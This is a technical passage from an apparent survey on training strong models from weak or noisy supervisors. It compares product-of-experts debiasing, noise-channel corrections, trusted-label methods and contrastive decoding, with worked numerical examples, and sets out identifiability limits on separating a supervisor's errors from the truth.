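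Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, half of them long. It is always right on the short ones but gives the wrong answer to 80 percent of the long ones. If the correct answer to half of the long questions is yes, the supervisor's label is yes for

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$$

of them. Length predicts whether the supervisor is *wrong*, but it says nothing about which label the supervisor gives. An expert that sees only length outputs 50 percent for every question, its log-odds are zero, and the product of experts is the same as ordinary training. A learned weight, as in the learned-mixin, does not help either, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

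The student may end up less accurate than its supervisor. If it can predict which answer the supervisor is more likely to give and always picks that one, it gets every short question right and every long one wrong, for an accuracy of 50 percent compared with the supervisor's 60 percent.

When the answers are unbalanced, the expert learns a pattern, but the wrong one. If the correct answer to 70 percent of the long questions is yes, the supervisor answers yes to 38 percent of the long questions. The expert learns to predict no, and training pushes the student towards yes on every long question. This moves the student slightly closer to the truth where the answer is yes and further from it where the answer is no. The two cases need opposite corrections, but an expert that sees only length must apply the same one to both. This error breaks the first condition, so training the expert more carefully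 would not make the product work.

### The noise channel

A noise channel describes the supervisor's errors as a set of probabilities: for each true label, how likely is the supervisor to give each possible label? If $y$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the one the supervisor gives,

$$P(\tilde{y}=j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}(x)\, P(y=i \mid x), \qquad T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x).$$

The simplest channels use the same probabilities, $T_{ij}$, for every input. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use such a channel in a method called forward correction:

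1. The student predicts the probability of each *true* label.
2. The channel converts these into probabilities for the supervisor's labels.
3. The loss compares the converted prediction with the label the supervisor gave, and training updates the student.
4. After training, the developer discards the channel and uses the student's own prediction.

Suppose a supervisor checks solutions to problems. It accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. If the student gives a solution a 30 percent chance of being correct, the converted prediction is that the supervisor accepts it with probability

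$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55.$$

If the supervisor does accept 55 percent of solutions like this one, the student's estimate of 30 percent is right and training doesn't change it. Without the channel, the student would learn 55 percent and classify the solution as correct.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient in forward correction pulls the student's prediction towards the probability of each true label given the supervisor's label. When the supervisor accepts the solution, that probability is 0.27/0.55, or 0.49, so the student's 0.30 gets an upward push of 0.19. In ordinary training, the push would be 0.70. When the supervisor rejects the solution, the probability that it is correct is 0.07, so the downward push is 0.23. Over 100 such solutions, 55 upward pushes of 0.19 balance 45 downward pushes of 0.23.

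Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the exact channel and unlimited data, forward correction has the same best student as training on true labels. The channel must be invertible, which with two labels means the supervisor accepts correct and wrong solutions at different rates. They also describe backward correction, which applies the inverse of the channel to the loss. In this example, an accepted solution would count 1.2 times as "correct" and −0.2 times as "wrong". The corrected loss equals the true-label loss on average, but the negative weights can make training unstable, and forward correction usually did better in their experiments.

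A channel that depends on length can handle both of the earlier errors. In the channel for the supervisor that reverses long questions, a true yes gets the label yes 20 percent of the time and a true no gets it 80 percent of the time. So when the supervisor answers yes to only 20 percent of some kind of long question, the student infers that the answer is yes. In the rater's channel, the longer answer wins 97 percent of the time when it is better and 69 percent when it is worse, so a 69 percent win rate is evidence that the shorter answer is better.

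### Estimating the channel

Developers rarely know these probabilities. Patrini and colleagues estimate them from the supervisor's labels alone by assuming that every class has some unmistakable examples. They train a network on the supervisor's labels, find the inputs it assigns to each class with the most confidence, and use its predictions on those inputs to estimate the channel. If the network gives the clearest correct solutions a 90 percent chance of being accepted, the channel's entry for accepting a correct solution is 0.9.

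The table shows test accuracy after some labels were changed to those of similar classes or, for film reviews, to the opposite class. The first column gives the percentage of labels changed within the affected classes. For film reviews, 5 percent of the labels in the other class were also changed.

| Data | Clean labels | Ordinary training | Exact channel | Estimated channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
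| Handwritten digits, 60 percent | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, 60 percent | 90.1 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| Photographs, 100 classes, 60 percent | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| Film reviews, 40 percent | 87.8 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

Forward correction nearly undoes the damage from wrong labels when it uses the exact channel, but it sometimes does much worse with an estimated one. On the photographs with 100 classes, correction with the estimated channel was no better than ordinary training.

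A small set of trusted labels makes estimation easier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version gold loss correction:

1. Train a classifier on the supervisor's labels, so that it predicts what the supervisor would say.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average its predicted probabilities. Each average is one row of the channel.
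3. Train a new student with forward correction on the supervisor's labels and with the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

If the classifier predicts an average acceptance probability of 90 percent for the trusted correct solutions and 40 percent for the wrong ones, these averages give the channel in the example. The calculation assumes that the true label gives no further information about the supervisor's label once the input is known, which holds for a supervisor that sees only the input.

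One of their experiments resembles the weak-to-strong setup. They briefly trained an image classifier, drew labels at random from a flattened version of its predictions, and trained a new network on them. On the photographs with 10 classes, only 40 percent of these labels were right. When 1 percent of the data had trusted labels, ordinary training on all the data had an error rate of 28.3 percent, and gold loss correction lowered it to 26.9 percent. With 10 percent trusted labels, the correction lowered the error rate from 25.9 to 19.2 percent. Training on the trusted labels alone gave 31.3 percent. Ordinary training produced a network far more accurate than its labels, which suggests that most of the mistakes were random enough to average out. A supervisor whose mistakes follow a clear pattern would be a harder test.

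Expectation-maximisation estimates the channel and the true labels together, without needing trusted labels. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) explains the idea: anyone who knew the true labels could work out the annotators' error rates, and anyone who knew the error rates could estimate the true labels. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

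- In the expectation step, it computes the probability of each true label from the supervisor's label, the student's prediction and the current channel.
- In the maximisation step, it treats these probabilities as fractional counts, re-estimates the channel from them and updates the student.

If the supervisor accepted 55 of 100 solutions like the one above, the expectation step estimates that 27 of the accepted solutions and 3 of the 45 rejected ones are correct. The maximisation step then gives acceptance rates of 90 percent for correct solutions (27 of 30) and 40 percent for wrong ones (28 of 70). These rates are the same as before, so the algorithm has converged.

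Expectation-maximisation could also have converged to a different answer. A supervisor that never makes mistakes would accept the same share of solutions if 55 percent were correct, as would one that accepts 40 percent of correct solutions and 90 percent of wrong ones if 70 percent were correct. Differences between inputs can rule out some of these alternatives, but swapping the two classes throughout always fits equally well. The result therefore depends on a good starting point, and labels from several annotators help. In earlier work on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images with unreliable labels, researchers first trained on 50,000 clean labels to help expectation-maximisation.

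Recent methods still use these ideas. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) uses expectation-maximisation to update the channel and the share of each class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the channel from noisy labels alone and avoids the swapped solution by assuming that correct labels dominate. A supervisor that reverses the labels on 80 percent of long questions violates that assumption, so a developer would need trusted labels for some long questions.

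### Channels that depend on the input

The same 2026 paper describes using a single channel for all inputs as the standard assumption and notes that this can work even when the error rate varies. But a single channel cannot correct the supervisor that fails on long questions. Averaged over all questions, that supervisor is wrong 40 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Forward correction with this average makes the student more confident in the answer the supervisor gives more often, including on long questions, where that answer is wrong.

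The developer could estimate one channel for short questions and another for long ones. Each channel needs its own trusted examples, and each further feature multiplies the number of channels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* mentions methods that let the channel vary freely with the input, but Feng and colleagues note that such a channel generally can't be identified without strong assumptions.

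Results are weaker on real errors than on artificial ones. Patrini and colleagues calculated a single channel for Clothing1M from clean labels, and forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 percent. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2 percent, and fine-tuning the corrected model on them gave 80.4 percent.

Language models also make errors that depend on context. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had Llama-3-70b label the relation between two terms in a sentence, choosing from nine options. BERT reached 51.6 percent accuracy after ordinary training on these labels. Adding NPC, a method that corrects a classifier's predictions with a transition matrix, lowered this to 50.7 percent. The paper's own method reached 64.3 percent. It uses similar texts to identify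 likely true labels, then trains a generative model to predict the true label from the text and the noisy label. The gain may come as much from the information in neighbouring examples as from a better model of the errors.

### When the exact channel is not enough

Forward correction can fail even with the exact channel if the student memorises its training data. Feng and colleagues tested forward correction with the exact channel on image datasets with artificial label noise. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell to about the same level as without correction.

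The guarantee for forward correction assumes that the student learns how often the supervisor gives each label to a kind of input. A large network can instead fit each training example separately, and each example has only one label. If the supervisor accepted a solution, the student minimises the loss by assigning probability 1 to the solution being correct, because correct solutions are more likely to be accepted. If the supervisor rejected it, the student minimises the loss by assigning probability 0. The student ends up copying the labels, as it would without the channel.

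Limiting what the student can memorise sometimes helps. With 90 percent of the labels randomised on the 10-class photographs, forward correction reached 42.9 percent accuracy and ordinary training 42.7. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, and blended pairs of training images, forward correction reached 82.5 percent. On Clothing1M, the same approach scored 61.9 percent, below ordinary training at 69.0, while training the whole pretrained network with blended images scored 72.2. Collecting several labels for each image also helped, because the training data then showed how often each label occurs.

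A product of experts has the same weakness, because the expert's finite log-odds make no difference once the student is certain of a memorised label.

### Choosing between a product and a channel

| | Product of experts | Noise channel |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the error | Adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for a given length | Changes each true label with a fixed probability for a given length |
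| What the developer needs | The size of the length effect, separate from quality | Error rates for each true label, usually from trusted labels |
| One-sided error | Removes it if the expert is exact | Removes it if the error rates are right |
| Label-flipping error | Misses it when the classes are balanced | Removes it if the channel depends on the right feature |

For one-sided errors, the better choice depends on how the error rate varies. Suppose most pairs are as in the rater example, but in a few, quality favours the shorter answer by only 1.2 to 1. The rater picks the longer answer in 88 percent of these. Under a channel that depends only on length, the longer answer wins 69 percent of the time when it is worse and 97 percent when it is better. Since 88 is closer to 97, the student gives the longer answer a 0.68 probability of being better and gets these pairs wrong.

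When trained in a product with the exact length expert, the student picks the right answer, because the length effect is the same 9 to 1 on close pairs as on clear ones. It gives the longer answer a probability of 0.45. But with the expert that learned 5 to 1 from the rater's labels, the student gives the longer answer a probability of 0.60 and again picks the wrong answer.

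## Using the weak supervisor itself as the bias expert

Building a length expert requires someone to have noticed the preference for length, and building a noise channel requires error rates. In the weak-to-strong setup, the developer usually has neither, but does have the supervisor, a weak model that makes every mistake the developer wants to remove. The developer could freeze the supervisor, use it as the bias expert, and train the student in a product with it. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this idea as of December 2026, but a short calculation shows that it fails if the labels also come from the supervisor.

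### Why the student learns nothing useful

Let $w$ be the supervisor's log-odds of "yes" on a question and $m$ the student's. The combined prediction has log-odds $m + w$. With soft labels, the target is the supervisor's own probability, which has log-odds $w$. The two match exactly when $m = 0$, so the ideal student gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent on every question. Training removes any initial leaning toward "yes" or "no", even a correct one. For preference data, Burns and colleagues compute each soft label from the difference between the supervisor's scores for two answers. A student trained in the product would learn to give both answers the same score.

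A learned weight on the expert doesn't help. With weight $g$, the student's best log-odds are $(1-g)w$, where $w$ is the supervisor's log-odds. The student copies the supervisor when $g$ is 0 and learns nothing when $g$ is 1. If a penalty raises $g$ to 2, the student learns to give the opposite of the supervisor's answer.

With hard labels, the label is the answer to which the supervisor gives the higher probability. If that is "yes", the gradient pushes the student towards "yes" no matter what the student currently predicts. This is also true of ordinary training, where students still beat their supervisors because they fail to learn some of the mistakes. The product only changes how much each example counts, and it gives more weight to the examples whose labels are more likely to be wrong. At the start of training, an example whose label has a 95 percent probability under the supervisor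 produces a gradient of 0.05, while one whose label has a 55 percent probability produces 0.45. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors were usually well calibrated, so about 5 percent of the 95 percent labels and 45 percent of the 55 percent labels would be wrong. If there are equal numbers of each, wrong labels supply 25 percent of the initial gradient in ordinary training and 41 percent in the product.

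In NLI, the useful examples were those where the weak model was confident and the label showed it was wrong. Sanh and colleagues note that they rely on the gold labels to recognise these errors. When the supervisor writes the labels, there are no such examples, because the label is always the supervisor's preferred answer. Drawing each label at random from the supervisor's probabilities would create some disagreements, but these would occur by chance and cancel out on average, leaving the student at 50 percent again.

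A better loss cannot fully solve this, because the labels alone are not enough to distinguish the truth from the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisor outputs and trained students, but different truths. In one case, a student has a higher average squared error than its supervisor (4.25 versus 3.25). In the other, the same student has a lower one (8.25 versus 11.25). Without correct labels, no method can reliably determine whether training on the supervisor's labels helped.

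### Correct labels for some examples

Suppose the developer obtains correct labels for some examples and trains the student on those, with the supervisor as the frozen expert. The supervisor is now confidently wrong on some of them, so the student can learn from the supervisor's mistakes. The student learns the log-odds of the truth minus the supervisor's log-odds. The table shows the result for four questions whose correct answer is probably "yes". The second column gives the probability of "yes" given all the evidence available to the student.

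| Supervisor's judgment | Full evidence | Supervisor | Student alone | Student and supervisor combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Right but too confident | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Right but too hesitant | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The student therefore has problems at deployment whether it is used alone or combined with the supervisor. Alone, it does well on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, but it has lost much of what the supervisor got right, and even answers "no" to the second question. Combined with the supervisor, an ideal student gets all four questions right, but a real student may have learned only part of the correction. If it has learned a third of the correction for the last question, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.77 alone and 0.45 in combination, so the supervisor's mistake returns.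 Utama and colleagues saw something similar in NLI, where adding the expert back at test time also brought back the original failures on HANS.

The problem is worse with a supervisor than with a length expert, because the supervisor has learned much more of the task. When Sanh and colleagues trained a main model against their largest expert, the main model did worse than chance on ordinary MNLI examples.

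Adding the ordinary loss on the correct labels is again a compromise. Sanh and colleagues also tried this on FEVER, where the product alone lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 85.6 to 82.0 percent and raised its accuracy on the symmetric test set from 55.1 to 60.0 percent. With the ordinary loss added, the accuracies were 85.3 and 57.9 percent. This recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave up almost half of the gain, although scores on the symmetric set varied by a few points between runs.

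It is also unclear why a developer with correct labels would use the expert. Unlike a shortcut in NLI, the supervisor's mistakes do not appear in correct labels, so a student can train on those labels directly. The supervisor might still reduce the amount of labeled data needed if correcting its answers is easier than learning the task from scratch, but then it has to stay in use after training.

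Correct labels may be more useful for deciding which of the supervisor's labels to use. Gold loss correction, described earlier, uses correct labels to estimate the supervisor's error rates. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses them to train a small network that takes a weak model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. The network was trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, then applied to a weak model's answers on five other multiple-choice datasets. The student trained only on the answers that the network scored highest.

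A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8 percent before training, and its weak supervisor was right 43.1 percent of the time. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7 percent, training on the filtered ones raised it to 80.9, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2. Filtering helped much less with a different family of models, where the largest student scored 86.0 percent with random weak labels, 87.1 with filtered labels and 87.0 with correct ones.

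Filtering avoids the deployment dilemma because the student learns whole answers rather than corrections. However, it removes most of the examples the supervisor gets wrong, so the student has to generalise to them from examples the supervisor gets right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the filter worked on new datasets in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

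A developer may need only a few correct labels to find out whether weak supervision is worth using. In the linear setting that Li and Cai study, whether a student outperforms a single supervisor depends on one unknown average, which correct labels can estimate. Choosing how to weight k supervisors requires estimating at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses.

### Labels from a more careful supervisor

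If correct labels are unavailable, the developer could ask the same rater to take more time, or pay for a better one, and use the hasty rater's judgments as the bias expert. The earlier rater favours the better answer by 4 to 1 based on quality and the longer answer by 9 to 1 based on length. With more time, the preference for length might fall to 3 to 1 while the judgment of quality stays the same.

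When the longer answer is worse, the hasty rater's odds of picking it are 9 to 4, and the careful rater's are 3 to 4. When the longer answer is better, the odds are 36 to 1 and 12 to 1. In both cases, dividing the careful rater's odds by the hasty rater's gives 1 to 3, so the student learns to prefer the shorter answer by 3 to 1 in every pair. Quality cancels out because both raters judge it equally well, leaving only the difference in their length bias.

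This student would be useless by itself, but it contains the right correction. Applying the correction once to the hasty rater's odds gives the careful rater's judgment. Applying it twice removes the length bias, because the extra time happened to remove exactly half of it on the log-odds scale. In practice, the developer would need pairs with known correct answers to find that fraction. Any mistake that both raters make equally would cancel out in the difference between them, so it would remain in the corrected judgment.

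### A smaller imitator of the supervisor

Another option is to train a small model to imitate the supervisor and use that model as the bias expert. This is the method of Sanh and colleagues with the supervisor's labels as targets instead of gold labels, so it needs no correct labels. The student learns whatever the small model failed to copy from the supervisor.

This approach works if the supervisor's mistakes are easier to copy than its knowledge. That is plausible for simple biases such as length, and Burns and colleagues found that smaller students agreed with more of their supervisors' mistakes than larger students did. But a small model trained to imitate the supervisor will also copy the easy parts of the task, and it may miss more complicated mistakes.

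For example, suppose the correct answer is "yes". Real evidence contributes +2 to the supervisor's log-odds, a simple shortcut contributes −1.5, and a more complicated mistake contributes −1. The total is −0.5, so the supervisor answers "no". If the imitator learns only the shortcut, the student is left with +1 and answers "yes". But if the imitator also learns half of the real evidence, the student is left with +1 from evidence and −1 from the complicated mistake, so it is undecided. The complicated mistake now counts for twice as much relative to the evidence as it did in the supervisor's labels.

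Unlike the supervisor, an imitator sometimes disagrees confidently with the label. But if the imitator is right, training pushes the student hard towards the wrong label, as happens with mislabelled examples in NLI. The developer can't tell how often this happens without correct labels.

### The student's own predictions

A strong pretrained student may already be able to answer some questions that the supervisor gets wrong, so its own predictions are also informative. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a "product confidence loss," which closely resembles a product of experts. They multiply the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, rescale the result, and train the student to predict it, treating the target as fixed at each step.

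Debiasing uses the product as the *prediction*, which divides the expert out of the student. The product confidence loss instead uses the product as the *target*, which multiplies the supervisor in. The table compares the size of the push towards "yes" when the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.73.

| Training on soft labels | Student at 0.50 | Student at 0.05 | Student's probability when the push ends |
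|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Product of experts, supervisor as expert | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Product confidence loss | 0.23 | 0.07 | Approaches 1 |

An undecided student moves toward the supervisor's answer as in ordinary training, but a student that is already confident in "no" moves only slightly at each step. This may let it keep some correct answers that ordinary training would overwrite. However, every step still pushes toward the supervisor's answer, multiplying in the same prediction as if it were new evidence. With enough training on this question alone, even the confident student would end up agreeing with the supervisor. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Weak to strong generalization* (2025), suggests limiting the total influence of a weak model's labels for a related reason: a strong enough student that sees enough of them will learn to mimic the weak model.

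In preliminary experiments, the product confidence loss consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the study's main method, an auxiliary confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not help. This is expected, because the geometric mean averages the two models' log-odds, so training stops changing the student's prediction only once it equals the supervisor's.

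A more elaborate approach combines the student's predictions with an estimate of how reliable the supervisor is. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better ways to train on weak labels. One method the agents found, "EM posterior", works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student for its answer to each example, using several prompts and both orders of the options.
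2. Fit a noise channel in which the supervisor's error rates depend on features such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the channel with the student's answers to estimate the probability of each true label.
4. Train the student on these estimates, then use its new predictions to repeat the process.

If the supervisor seems unreliable on an example, the estimate relies mostly on the student's own answer. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning. The agents could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, which makes the result look better than it should. When the researchers tried the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved accuracy by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the model's initial preferences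 were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because of how they asked the model for its preferences.

This approach requires a student that can already answer correctly. If the student makes the same mistake as the supervisor, its agreement makes the wrong label look more reliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore stresses finding out whether the strong model can answer correctly before trying to improve the supervision. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) raises theoretical doubts as well. It analyses a statistical model in which neither training on weak labels nor refining them first meets the paper's criteria for success. The paper proposes an alternative that has better guarantees but is impractical to implement.

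### Subtracting a weak model at inference

Contrastive decoding also combines a strong and a weak model, but during text generation and without further training. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each possible token by the strong model's log-probability minus the weak model's. The aim is to favour what only the strong model has learned.

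The plain difference has the same flaw as the student trained against its supervisor. When both models are nearly certain of the right token, the difference is close to zero, and an implausible token can score higher. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep this restriction and also keep a full copy of the strong model's prediction:

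$$p \propto p_{\text{strong}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}}{p_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Where the models agree, the ratio is 1 and the strong model's prediction is unchanged. In the two-rater example, using the careful rater as the strong model and setting $\beta = 1$ gives exactly the judgment without length bias.

This could in principle correct a student that has copied part of its supervisor's error. If the true signal is equally strong in both models and the student has copied a third of the error, $\beta = 0.5$ removes the copied part. But if the student has copied the supervisor completely, the ratio is 1 everywhere and subtraction changes nothing. Contrastive decoding normally avoids this problem because the strong model was trained on text, not on the weak model's labels.

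Results depend on both the strength of the subtraction and the choice of weak model. On school mathematics problems, O'Brien and Lewis paired a 65-billion-parameter strong model with a 1.5-billion-parameter weak one. Accuracy was 51.0 percent without subtraction, 57.7 percent with $\beta = 0.25$, and 44.6 percent with $\beta = 1$. Using a 7-billion-parameter weak model lowered accuracy, much as an overly capable bias expert harms product-of-experts training. Subtraction also lowered scores on two tests of factual recall by about two points.

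Some reported gains may come from the restriction on tokens rather than the subtraction. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tests this for models that process both images and text, and calls such gains spurious. O'Brien and Lewis ran a similar check on mathematics. When they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, the restriction alone gave no benefit, so the subtraction contributed there.

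The published method closest to using the supervisor as its own bias expert is *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025). It subtracts the weak model as it was before training on preference data from the version after training, and uses the difference to write better examples for the student. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.2 on two chatbot benchmarks before training, 35.9 after training on the weak model's ordinary answers, and 48.0 after training on the contrastive ones. A further stage of preference training raised this to 52.7.

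The extra information comes from the preference data used to train the later version. Subtraction can weaken mistakes that were already in the earlier version, but it strengthens anything that the preference training added, including any bias towards long answers. The student may have picked up such a bias. On AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks, the full method raised the student's win rate by 21.7 points, but by only 10.7 after correcting for answer length.

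## What has to be known about the errors beforehand

Every remedy described so far uses something besides the supervisor's labels, such as a feature that somebody named or a set of trusted labels. As Li and Cai's argument showed, the labels alone are not enough. On the log-odds scale, the proof takes one line. Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-odds of the supervisor's label on input $x$, made up of a part due to the truth, $t(x)$, and a part due to bias, $b(x)$. Then for any other bias $b'$,

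$$\ell = t + b = (\ell - b') + b'.$$

A "truth" equal to $\ell - b'$, combined with the bias $b'$, predicts exactly the same labels.

For example, suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 80 times in 100, which is odds of 4 to 1. All of these explanations fit, because the odds from quality and from bias multiply:

| Explanation | Odds for the longer answer from quality | Odds from bias | Combined |
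|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are better | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Raters are biased | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Some of each | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Raters dislike length | 8 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 |

A developer who trains an expert to predict these labels from length alone, and then subtracts its full contribution, is assuming that the raters' preference for longer answers is a bias. Using ordinary training instead means assuming that longer answers are better.

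Noise channels have the same problem. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a supervisor that answers "yes" to some input 70 percent of the time. One possibility is that the true answer is certain to be yes and the supervisor is wrong 30 percent of the time. Another is that the true answer is yes with a probability of 70 percent, and the supervisor misses 10 percent of the yeses and wrongly answers yes to about 23 percent of the noes.

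### Two earlier versions of the argument

AI safety researchers ran into this limit when they studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. Paul Christiano set out the difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015):

1. Suppose a developer has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do after any sequence of observations.
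2. To make better decisions than the person, an AI system has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes.
3. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, cannot supply that knowledge, because a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces the mistakes too.
4. People are not rational agents with some random noise added. Describing how they go wrong is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

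Christiano concludes that the problem is wide open even with perfect data. Step 3 states the one-line proof in words. Step 4 is a judgment about human behaviour in general, but he makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks such a model can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. Among raters' errors, a preference for long answers seems closer to the driving case, while failing to notice a subtle flaw in a technical argument seems closer to designing a city.

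Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The developer knows the behaviour $\pi$ completely and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

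The natural response is to choose the simplest pair, as scientists do with theories that fit the data equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself. Each has a counterpart for a supervisor's labels:

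| Planner | Reward | Counterpart for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Always zero | The labels are all bias |
| Maximises the reward | Doing whatever the person does | The supervisor is never wrong |
| Minimises the reward | Not doing what the person does | The supervisor is always wrong |

Every pair of planner and reward also has a mirror image that reverses both, fits the behaviour equally well and takes about as long to describe. We therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simplest pair. These results assume that descriptions are written in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair is very short.

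Mindermann and Armstrong also claim that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* supports it by citing the amount of detail in human biases, disagreement within and between cultures about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple account. This evidence is weak because people's behaviour may be complicated as a result of their particular wants and biases, in which case the right pair could also be the shortest description. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture, because the mirror image is about as simple as the right pair, however simple that is.

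### Do modest assumptions suffice?

The main reply is that a developer can make some assumptions about the errors. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be enough. They point out that people routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, that people are right more often than wrong, is enough to rule out the mirror image.

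The length example shows how far assumptions of this kind go. Suppose the developer knows only that raters picked the longer answer 80 times in 100, and adds one assumption at a time:

1. *Raters are right more often than wrong.* This rules out raters who always pick the worse answer. It does not rule out unbiased raters, or biased ones who are right 70 percent of the time.
2. *The longer answer is better in exactly half the pairs.* The raters must now be biased, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. At 50 percent, they pick the longer answer 80 percent of the time whatever its quality. At 70 percent, they always pick it when it is better and pick it 60 percent of the time when it is worse.
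3. *Raters always pick the longer answer when it is better.* Their accuracy must now be 70 percent.

Three modest assumptions determine the error rate, so the reply is right in principle. But the assumptions have to be true, and a developer can't test them using the labels. If the longer answer is really better in 60 percent of pairs, the raters are right 80 percent of the time, and a developer who relied on the second assumption would overestimate their error rate by half. The assumptions also have to be about the particular error, so a general one such as "people are mostly rational" would not have been enough.

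### Knowing something about the error

Naming the feature that the bias depends on reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. If the bias depends only on length, it is the same for all pairs with the same difference in length, so the labels show how those pairs compare in quality. The labels still do not show how quality changes with length, so the developer has to make an assumption, such as that length carries no information about quality.

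If the expert sees only part of the input, the designer does not have to name the biased feature beforehand. In NLI, for instance, a hypothesis-only model learns which words spuriously correlate with the label. This approach assumes that the visible part contains no legitimate evidence for the label. NLI comes close to meeting this assumption because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Showing an expert two chatbot answers without the question is riskier, since an answer can be visibly wrong or badly written on its own. The expert would learn to recognise those faults, and the student would lose part of its ability to do so.

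A developer who knows neither a feature nor a suitable view can assume that the errors are simpler than the truth and use a small model as the expert. This assumption is more specific than a general preference for simple explanations, because it identifies the errors as the simpler part. It is wrong for a supervisor that checks arithmetic correctly but is fooled by sophisticated arguments, and training would then remove the supervisor's knowledge and keep its errors.

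### Trusted labels

A random sample of trusted labels measures the supervisor's error rate directly. With $n$ labels, an estimated error rate $e$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}.$$

Estimating an error rate of 20 percent from 100 trusted labels gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600 labels. Estimating separate rates for different kinds of input takes more labels for the same precision. If 100 labels are split evenly by question length (long or short) and correct answer (yes or no), each of the four groups has 25 labels, and the standard error for a 20 percent rate is 8 points.

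If these estimates are wrong, the student learns the wrong probabilities. The supervisor in the earlier example accepted 90 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, so a solution that it accepts 55 percent of the time has a 30 percent chance of being correct. If the developer estimates the 40 percent figure from 100 wrong solutions with trusted labels, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. With an estimate of 45 percent, the student learns that the solution has a 22 percent chance of being correct, and with an estimate of 35 percent, it learns 36 percent.

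Getting correct labels may be the harder part. The questions that experts can check are rarely a random sample. If the supervisor is wrong on 5 percent of those and 35 percent of the rest, an estimate of its overall error rate based on the trusted labels will be 5 percent, which is too low.

A developer who uses labels from a stronger model to check a weak supervisor will probably find too few errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each provider to judge other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

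### Three supervisors with independent errors

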